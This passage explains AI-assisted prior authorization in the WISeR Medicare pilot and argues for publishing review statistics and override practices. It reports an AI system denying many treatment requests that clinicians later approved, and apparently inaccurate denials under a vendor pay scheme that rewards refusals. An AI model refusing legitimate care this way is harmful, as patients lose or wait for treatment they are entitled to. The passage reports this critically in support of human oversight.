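Human review can make a large difference even when a company has a financial interest in refusals. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic cites figures from Texas, where the AI approved 62% of requests and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the approval rate to 84%. These figures don't show whether the remaining 16% were rightly refused, or how much harm the wait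 for a review caused.

These figures became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The records also showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Regulators could require hospitals and insurers to publish similar figures routinely, along with any targets for agreement with the software and the time staff have for each review. Patients could then see if an insurer's staff had little real freedom to override the software, for example because they were disciplined for departing from a prediction by more than 1%.
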